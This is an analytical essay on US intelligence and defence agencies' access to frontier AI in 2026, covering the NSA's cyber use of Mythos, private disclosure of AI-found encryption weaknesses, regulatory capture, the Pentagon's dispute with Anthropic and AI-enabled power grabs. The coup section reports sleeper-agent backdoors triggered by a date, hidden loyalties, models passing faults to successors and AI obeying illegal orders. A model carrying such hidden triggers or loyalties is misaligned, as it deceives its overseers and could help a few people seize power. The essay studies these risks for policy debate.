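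In April, it was unclear how the NSA was using Mythos. The Financial Times report in June about Anthropic's engineers inside the agency said the NSA was using the model for offensive cyber operations. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the Financial Times's sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* adds that the NSA's access was exempt from the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic products.

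There is evidence of defensive work too. Senator Mark Warner said in June that the NSA's director had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) includes a different account from an unnamed official, relayed by an editor at The Economist. The official said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a controlled test in which the NSA's own staff attacked internal networks to find weaknesses.

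The same official said those testers then lost access to Mythos, because they had it through Project Glasswing and the Commerce Department had just restricted the newest models. An official had said the restrictions were partly meant to give the government time to secure its own systems. If both accounts are right, the restrictions took a tool away from some of the people doing that work.

By August, as DiMolfetta recounts, current and former officials had told the New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks. They said the agency was also studying how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that people would always check that its use of AI complied with the law. But surveillance law limits whom the NSA may spy on, and does not govern whether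 software makers are told about flaws.

Offensive use does not necessarily harm the public. If Mythos finds a badly configured server in an Iranian military network, the NSA can keep that secret without harming Americans, but keeping a Windows flaw secret could harm them a great deal. The news reports do not show which kind of weakness the NSA has been finding, or how many flaws it has reported to software makers.

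### Months of private talks about encryption

The same conflict arises when a model finds weaknesses in encryption, but fixing them takes longer and affects almost everyone. According to VandeHei, the administration and AI companies held private talks on this subject in the summer of 2026. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

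In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both said they promptly told the government and then consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

The public heard nothing about this for months. On 1 October the NSA announced new measures to help move national security systems to post-quantum encryption, citing the threat from quantum computers. It may not yet have known about the weaknesses. The companies have declined to publish the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long officials knew before warning anyone.

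OpenAI also became more cautious. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) dates the instruction to mid-November and quotes Chen's warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

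On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. It had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the government. The cryptographers found the results interesting but not a threat to systems in use. Many people then confused these results with the weaknesses the companies had reported in private.

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The NSA separately told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the advice. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a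 mathematician who has worked on cryptography, calling such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

None of them named the affected encryption methods. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing but couldn't give all the details. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026), he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. Most of the encryption on the web uses these methods.

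Other specialists tried to work out what had been discovered. Soghoian reports that Valsorda, who had helped clear up the origin of the NIST curves in October, studied which methods the NSA wanted operators to remove. He inferred that the discovery might affect widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers may call a curve broken if an attack on it is faster than it should be, even if the attack is impractical. According to Faisal's summary, two sources told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA with 2,048-bit keys, the version most websites have used.

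*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Investors were more worried, and Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove ownership, lost more than a quarter of its value between Tuesday and Saturday that week.

The companies issued their statement on 5 December partly to end the confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how they and the administration coordinated their messages after a week of conflicting warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their discoveries. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

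### How serious did officials say the threat was?

Two of the descriptions below came from the NSA on the same day:

| Who | Date | Description |
|---|---|---|
| NSA alone | 2 December | "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" |
| NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office | 2 December | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" |
| British cybersecurity officials | 3 December | "no immediate threat" |
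| Anthropic and OpenAI | 5 December | Not "an immediate threat to the public" |

*Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the NSA's two descriptions. They can both be true, because the NSA's notice, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), counted the discoveries together with the existing danger from quantum computers and was written for people who protect military and intelligence secrets. Some of those secrets have to last for decades, and spies may already have copied the encrypted messages that contain them. A weakness that nobody can exploit before 2030 is a serious problem for those people and much less urgent for someone shopping online.

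The joint statement was reassuring but imprecise. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could be years away, or it could be immediate but affect only a few systems. The British officials and the two companies ruled out an immediate threat more plainly, but the companies added "to the public", which leaves open whether anyone else faces one.

The NSA's technical guidance was more useful but also left gaps. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods without saying that anyone had broken or weakened them. The agency allowed larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. NIST posted a short notice on 3 December that named no algorithms, and Soghoian thinks the notice may not have addressed the private discoveries. The public therefore got most of its technical information from an intelligence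 agency that many cryptographers distrust, partly because of Dual_EC_DRBG.

### Should companies pause research on encryption?

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary, the agency also wanted them to limit any later work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but he did not know whether every company had agreed.

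The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". The Straits Times, in *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), quotes the agency as saying it was protecting the companies from foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and staff. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The companies did not mention a request in their joint statement either. Even if the NSA had asked for a pause, its denial could be sincere, since officials might regard a pause in one sensitive field as protecting AI research in general.

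The day after the Times report, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued against slowing research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should sometimes delay publishing a discovery while others assess it and protect their systems. She also welcomes closer coordination with national security agencies, but she distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing discovery itself.

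Goldwasser argues that people trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure which methods are safe. She also argues that a pause in a few American companies would not stop rivals, because mathematical discoveries spread to other countries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but neither argument depends on that interest.

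Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. Goldwasser's second point does not fully address this fear. A rival that steals a method can skip the research, as the Soviet Union partly did with the plutonium bomb. If a company never develops the method, the rival has to find it on its own, which could take months or years.

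The right answer probably depends on the stage of the research. Defenders need to know that a method has a weakness and roughly how bad it is, so they know what to replace first. They gain much less when a company turns the weakness into a practical attack, while a thief gains much more. A pause on that last stage would be easier to justify than a pause on looking for weaknesses.

Even a successful pause would cover only part of the time defenders need. The administration's June order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching to post-quantum encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Rivals are unlikely to stay behind for that long. They also now know that American models have found something, much as Flerov guessed that there was a bomb project when nuclear papers disappeared from journals.

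Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their statement while keeping their own methods secret. That secrecy is consistent with her view of careful disclosure, at least for a while. But she values scrutiny by independent experts, and Soghoian understands that the outsiders who know about the discoveries have promised not to discuss them. Those who speak could lose access to the most important event in their field.

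### Did the NSA choose defence?

The NSA's warning of 2 December is some evidence that it will use early access to defend. Foreign governments could read the warning too, and if they follow its advice, the NSA will have more trouble reading their messages. VandeHei says the NSA issued it sooner than the companies had expected.

However, the NSA had little chance of keeping these weaknesses to itself. Two companies had found them separately, and others were likely to find them too. The agency would face a harder choice over a weakness that it alone had found, and it may already have faced that choice. According to Faisal, the New York Times reported that the NSA had spent months running its own AI tests of encryption standards and had closely guarded the results. Nobody has said whether officials outside the agency review those results.

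The NSA could also have exploited the weaknesses even if it warned the public, since each month it delayed the warning would have let it record more messages to decrypt later. No public evidence shows that it did this. The delay also has an innocent explanation, since officials needed time to check the mathematics and prepare advice. By comparison, software makers usually get about 90 days to fix flaws that are far simpler to repair.

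Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies did. He has no evidence that it did, but notes that the agency employs many mathematicians and that its successes at breaking codes are among its best-kept secrets. If it did know, it let the public rely on weak encryption and now has to urge a rushed and expensive replacement. The methods it told operators to remove in December were ones it had not approved for national security systems in the first place. That would make sense if the NSA had known of a problem, but also if it had wanted a wider margin of safety for state secrets than for everyone else's.

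## Who gains influence over whom?

An agency that tests or uses unreleased models needs the developers' cooperation, and the developers need officials' goodwill to release their models and win contracts, so each side can influence the other. Scholars call it capture when a public body starts to serve the companies it oversees or depends on. The term can also cover cases where officials use their power over a company for private or political ends.

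In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that companies often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. A $10 million safety test that a large company can easily afford may ruin a small one. Regulatory capture can also happen without anyone planning it, if officials mostly talk to people from one industry and come to see problems the way those people do.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies regulation, sets a demanding standard for proving regulatory capture. Critics have to show that a policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry worked to cause the shift. Close contact between officials and companies creates an opportunity for capture but does not meet that standard on its own.

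### How a company can influence an agency

Suppose an agency wants to use a new model to defend its networks but employs nobody who knows the model well. The developer lends it engineers, who set up the system, train the staff and advise on testing. A year later, hundreds of analysts rely on the model every day. If the agency's testers then find something dangerous in the developer's next version, the analysts will have a strong reason to hope for a quick release, which could affect the decision even if nobody is corrupt.

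Anthropic's engineers have helped the NSA with Mythos. Anthropic also put substantial resources into securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who thought the NSA's reported exemption from the Pentagon's ban showed that intelligence officials valued the model more than the ban implied. But he also said that contractors have always worked alongside government hackers.

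This is evidence of dependence, but no public evidence shows that the NSA treated an Anthropic model leniently in return. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in June even though some NSA testers were using one of them.

Secrecy makes such favours harder to detect. American agencies usually publish a draft rule, invite comments and explain what they changed. If a large developer asks for a requirement that only large developers can afford to meet, its rivals can read the request and object. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft framework in private, so outsiders cannot compare what they asked for with what they got.

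### How officials can influence a company

An official may be able to influence a developer without giving an order. Suppose the government is near the end of a 30-day review, and an official mentions that the White House dislikes the company's criticism of a bill. The company can ignore the remark, but it can't tell whether the testers will then prolong the review with more questions. Every week of delay costs it sales and gives a rival time to launch first, so it may decide to keep quiet about the bill.

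If the criteria were published, a company could compare its treatment with a rival's. Written reasons would give a judge something to review. Without either, a company that wanted to challenge a decision would have to accuse the people who will review its next model, and it would have little evidence. It might also keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors.

The two kinds of influence can reinforce each other. A developer that does what officials want may expect them to put its competitors at a disadvantage. Both sides would then prefer to keep the arrangement private.

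### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is a useful test case because it had conflicting duties and kept many secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it had to encourage companies to build nuclear power plants while protecting the public from accidents at those plants.

In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's own committee of reactor experts reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC allowed construction anyway, on the condition that the companies answer the safety questions before running the reactor. It did not publish the experts' report. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, although nobody was hurt.

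Congress oversaw the AEC through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The AEC had to keep the committee fully informed, even about secrets that most of Congress never saw. This gave the committee unusual power, because colleagues who doubted its advice had little information to argue with. But many of its members were enthusiastic about nuclear power, and some thought the AEC was developing it too slowly. They were more likely to press the AEC to build reactors than to ask whether it should slow down.

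The committee did sometimes act as a check. Its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, learned about the Fermi report through a commissioner who disagreed with his colleagues, and made the dispute public. In 1957 Congress required the AEC to publish its experts' reports on proposed reactors and to hold public hearings.

The AEC still withheld other safety research. In 1964 and 1965, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory revised a study of the worst possible reactor accident. They estimated as many as 45,000 deaths, up from 3,400 in the version the AEC published in 1957. Both estimates assumed that safety systems had failed, and the scientists could not say how unlikely that was. Officials therefore had some reason to fear the new figure would mislead people. They were also trying to persuade the public to accept much larger reactors, and they did not release the revised study until 1973.

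By then some of the AEC's own scientists were publicly questioning whether emergency cooling systems would work. In October 1974 Congress voted to split the AEC. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety and licensing, while a separate agency took over research and weapons. Distrust of the AEC was one reason, but Congress also wanted an agency to deal with the energy crisis. The Joint Committee lost its powers in 1977.

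The AEC clearly let its promotional work affect how it handled safety information, but it is less clear that industry had captured it. Many companies had been reluctant to build reactors until the government offered subsidies and limited their liability for accidents, so the AEC was often keener on nuclear power than they were. An agency can lose its independence because its own staff want a technology to succeed. The NSA has a similar conflict if it judges models that it also wants to use.

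### NIST's dependence on the NSA

An agency can also come to depend on another part of government. Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987 partly to stop the NSA from taking charge of security for civilian government computers. The law made NIST responsible for setting the standards, drawing on the NSA's technical advice.

NIST had little choice but to rely on that advice. It had about 16 people working on computer security, while the NSA had around 300 on the unclassified part of its work alone. In 1989 the two agencies set up a working group, with three members from each, to review proposals before NIST made them public. Disputes could go to cabinet secretaries and eventually to the president. The NSA could delay a standard, though it had no formal veto.

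In 1991 NIST proposed a standard for digital signatures that the NSA had designed, although NIST did not make this clear at first. A group of computer professionals had to sue for records that showed the extent of the NSA's role. The proposal limited keys to 512 bits, and NIST allowed keys of up to 1,024 bits only after outside cryptographers objected. NIST later relied on the NSA again for Dual_EC_DRBG.

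The NSA's influence over NIST is better evidence of capture than most of what happened in 2026. NIST's job was to protect civilian users, and the NSA, which had other interests, repeatedly influenced its standards. In 2014 outside advisers told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST's AI testing body, CAISI, could have the same problem with both developers and intelligence agencies, since it needs models from the former and classified knowledge from the latter.

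### Who got to see the framework?

In September 2026, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the testing framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's argument that secrecy helps the biggest developers because they have seen the rules and everyone else has not.

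The White House had shown the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The omission may have been innocent, since most of them had no model that the framework would cover. But a small developer needs to know the rules before it spends money on a model that might be covered. Its investors would want to know them too, because a delay of a few months that Google could easily withstand might bankrupt a start-up.

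The preview therefore gave large developers an advantage, whether or not they had asked for one. This created an opportunity for regulatory capture, but no public evidence shows that the developers asked officials to leave out their rivals, or that their comments on the draft made the rules worse for anyone else. Outsiders would need to see the drafts and the companies' comments to find out whether either happened.

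### What is a few weeks' early access worth?

Trusted partners also gain an advantage over their competitors. Bot Mutiny reported that the government drew the partners' names from AI companies' customer lists, so a bank that cannot afford a large contract with a leading developer may never become a partner. A developer could use the partner list to reward its best customers, and officials could remove a company they disliked. There is no public evidence that either has done so.

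Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a delay puts a business at a disadvantage when a competitor gets the model first. A delay that affects every business equally does not change which ones are ahead. Suppose two banks each have 1,000 flaws in software they wrote themselves, and a new model can find all of them. Once it has the model, each bank fixes half of its remaining flaws every two weeks. One bank is a trusted partner and gets the model early, while the other gets it on the day of general release, when attackers get it too.

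| Early access for the chosen bank | Its open flaws on release day | The excluded bank's open flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days, as with GPT-5.6 | 552 | 1,000 |
| 30 days | 226 | 1,000 |
| 60 days | 51 | 1,000 |

With a 30-day lead, the chosen bank would have less than a quarter as many unfixed flaws as its rival, and that ratio would stay the same as both kept making repairs. Criminals looking for an easy target would probably attack the excluded bank, which could be worse off than if neither bank had early access. The difference would be smaller for flaws in software that both banks buy from the same supplier, because the supplier's fix would protect both.

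Early access could bring a security firm more revenue. For example, if 120 large customers chose a security supplier each year, about ten would choose each month. If each paid $500,000 a year, and a month's lead won the firm three customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival, the firm would gain $1.5 million a year for as long as they stayed. The rival might not win those customers even after it got the same model a month later.

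The advantage partners gain from early access would grow if the same companies were partners every time. In a hypothetical case with four releases a year and a 30-day lead on each, they would have a better model than their competitors for about a third of the year. A rule restricting partners to defensive work on their own systems would reduce the advantage.

Hayes and colleagues note that developers gave favoured customers early access before the government became involved. A bank that one developer turned down could try another, but if officials reject a bank, it may lose early access to every leading American model at once. Hayes and colleagues also relay a warning from policy analysts that officials could use this power against companies that fall out of favour.

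### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented case of officials pressuring a developer began with a military contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

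On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to comply. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. By September it was still the only American company to have received one, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

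The government had substantial reasons for its position. Military commanders answer to elected leaders, and Hegseth did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful operations. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in illegal mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. Anthropic could reply that it was therefore asking the Pentagon to give up very little, but officials objected to a private company setting the limit.

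Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's assessment, also worried that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour in a later version. He said the company had suggested that officials call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its rules, which would be hard to accept in combat. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding and that it had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

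### What the courts decided

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures challenged in her court, and on 27 August she ruled that they were illegal. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising them, which violated its right to free speech. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael. Two days after writing it, he emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". The government also kept discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos.

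Lin thought neither fact was consistent with a real fear of sabotage. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but the law gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The court applied a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product to stop it from working. The majority held that good intentions made no difference because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not access a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, but it would train every new version the Pentagon needed. The majority also found that officials had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

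Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, while Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to agree to Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business. Neither case is over, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).

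The court had not responded by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October.

### Did the pressure work?

Hegseth openly threatened Anthropic to make it change its terms, so the attempt at coercion is well documented. Whether it was also capture depends on his motive. If he wanted elected leaders to control military tools, he had a public purpose, even if his methods were excessive. If he wanted to punish a critic, he was using public power for political ends. Lin concluded that he was punishing a critic, while the majority in Washington saw a disagreement about a contract.

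Anthropic kept its two restrictions, but the dispute may have influenced other companies. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. CCIA, a technology trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the Washington ruling has increased contractors' uncertainty. A smaller company might have accepted the Pentagon's terms because it could not afford years in court.

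Control over releases may give officials more influence than contracts do. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon for months, but it promised more early access within three weeks of the Commerce Department's order that took its newest models offline in June. Promising access was easier than yielding to the Pentagon because it did not require Anthropic to drop a restriction it considered essential. But the company could also survive much more easily without the Pentagon's business than without a product to sell.

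Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court partly because the dispute was public. Hegseth had announced his ban on social media, and the government had to give Judge Lin the records behind it. A developer that receives a quiet request during a review under secret rules would have much less evidence to show a judge.

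## Could exclusive access concentrate power?

A government needs thousands of soldiers, officials and contractors to carry out its decisions, and any of them can refuse. Some researchers worry that a small group with sole use of much stronger AI would need far fewer of these people. The group could then take or keep power without most people's consent.

### Fewer people who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the fullest version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They start from the fact that no ruler acts alone. In December 2024, for example, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and lawmakers got inside and voted the declaration down. Martial law ended after about six hours.

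Davidson and colleagues think AI could weaken this check. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey the leader instead of the law. Someone at an AI developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that other people rely on. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons.

The argument depends on the premise that people who seize power need many others to cooperate. This has mostly been true, but Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for some coups when the rest of the army stayed out. AI could therefore make a coup easier even if it replaced only a small force.

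It also assumes that AI can do these people's jobs. Models can already do much of the work of hackers, programmers and analysts who read intercepted messages. Soldiers and police are harder to replace, because holding a building or arresting someone takes people or very capable robots. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control, the two uses that would most reduce a government's need for people willing to cooperate.

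An AI would also have to obey illegal orders to help someone seize power. A model that refused them might be a better check than a frightened conscript, since every copy would refuse. But testers often receive versions without safeguards, and anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model.

Hidden loyalties are more speculative, although researchers have built simple versions of the hidden behaviour that such loyalties would need. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2024 experiment with "sleeper agents", models that pass safety tests but misbehave when triggered. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but added security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Delaney and Acharya also warn that a corrupted model could pass its faults on to models it helps to train.

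Loyalty to a person would be harder to build than a response to a date, because the model would have to recognise chances to help that person and hide what it was doing. Inspectors can also find some hidden aims. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. A hidden loyalty is less likely to be discovered if only one agency or company inspects the model, particularly if the model is loyal to the head of that agency or company.

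The last assumption is that nobody else will have comparable AI in time to resist. This is the argument's weakest assumption today, because several companies have models of similar strength and the public can use most of them.

### Developing advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worries about models that the public does not know exist. His essay for the group, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. He guesses that companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it.

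Kokotajlo expects companies to keep AGI secret for longer than that. Their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a shutdown. They would still want to tell the White House, because a president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, while one who was already involved would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor.

In this scenario, a few dozen people would be responsible for checking the AI's safety, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. They would be slow to consult outside experts because each one might leak. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely trust an AI that did not share their aims. If the AI did work as intended, the same small group would have unprecedented power. He thinks even well-meaning leaders might misuse it, perhaps by asking the AI how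 to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China would find out about a secret American project even if the American public did not. He wants the public to know what the strongest models can do and outside scientists to be able to study them, but he does not want terrorists to get the weights. He says he is not confident in his reasoning.

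The Manhattan Project supports his point about foreign spies, since Stalin knew about the bomb before Truman did. The point is less convincing for rival American companies, which probably cannot spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. These companies could learn from an announcement that a result is possible and where to look for it.

Unless a model is worth more for their own research, companies also have a strong reason to sell it, because customers pay for the hardware. The pattern so far is mixed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview while withholding it from most people. But a small group of companies and officials knew for months about encryption weaknesses that AI models had found, and they decided among themselves when to tell everyone else.

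### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The United States has previously let a small group make a momentous decision in secret. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted an urgent effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked its scientific advisers whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. The advisers were led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war. All eight at the meeting opposed the effort, and six of them wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". The AEC's commissioners also opposed it, three to two. President Truman then consulted the secretaries of state and defence and David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman. The three men met him for about seven minutes on 31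 January 1950. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and approved the work.

A senator had mentioned the hydrogen bomb on television in November, so the public knew roughly what officials were considering. But the advisers could not publish their reasons, and their report stayed secret until the 1970s. Even after Truman's announcement, the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* cut technical passages from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the bomb. Officials oversaw the burning of 3,000 copies already printed.

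An open debate would probably have led to the same decision. Polls found that most Americans supported the bomb, and the chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy had pressed Truman to build it. Soviet physicists were already working on their own bomb. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

Secrecy still made the decision less informed. The design that supporters had in mind in January 1950 turned out not to work, and physicists found a practical one only the following year. Most members of Congress could not have known how uncertain the project was.

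### The Oppenheimer hearing

The advisers of 1949 could at least disagree in private. Four years later, officials took away Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and his advice on the hydrogen bomb was part of the case against him.

The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. The charges also covered his past friendships with communists, which officials had known about when they cleared him during the war. At a closed hearing in 1954, the AEC's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyer could not read. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's phone and reported his conversations with his lawyers to Lewis Strauss, the AEC's new chairman.

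The hearing panel found that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The AEC's commissioners agreed by four votes to one. The dissenter was Henry Smyth, who had written the army's public account of the bomb project in 1945. The commissioners ruled a day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire. His access would have ended then anyway, so the ruling did more to discredit him than to protect secrets.

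Historians disagree about how much Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb contributed to the loss of his security clearance. He admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend who had raised the possibility of passing information to the Soviet Union. The commissioners said they relied on his character and associations, not his advice, and a less famous physicist with the same record might well have lost his clearance too. But Strauss disliked Oppenheimer and had opposed him in the 1949 argument over the bomb, and in 2022 the Department of Energy cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

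Whatever the officials' motives, a clearance decision can remove someone from a debate. After Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, he could still speak in public, but he could no longer see the plans he wanted to criticise. Other advisers had learned that they might lose their own clearances if they disagreed.

### Did the bomb make presidents more powerful?

Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that exclusive control of the atomic bomb concentrated power in the US presidency. He thinks the Manhattan Project taught later presidents to run large programmes with secret budgets and little involvement from Congress. The president also gained sole authority to order a nuclear attack, and Wills thinks this led the rest of government to defer to the president on other matters.

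Elaine Scarry's *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) makes an argument closer to the one about AI. Scarry argues that a conventional war needs the consent of many people because Congress has to declare it and large numbers of soldiers have to fight it. Nuclear weapons let a president and a few officers kill millions of people without the consent of either.

Other historians trace the growth of presidential power to causes that predate the atomic bomb. Arthur Schlesinger Jr., in *The Imperial Presidency* (1973), described how presidents gained power in earlier wars, including the Civil War. Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without a declaration of war, but they fought with conventional weapons. Alex Wellerstein argues that Truman took personal control of atomic bombs partly to restrain the military. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody use another bomb without his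 permission.

Nuclear weapons are also of little use against opponents at home. President Nixon could have launched a nuclear attack in the summer of 1974, but that power did not help him when the Supreme Court unanimously ordered him to hand over his White House tapes. He resigned about two weeks later. AI that could read everyone's messages, break into opponents' computers and write persuasive propaganda would be much more useful to a president in that position. Wills is more convincing about secrecy, because presidents could apply the habits of the Manhattan Project to many programmes that had nothing to do with bombs.

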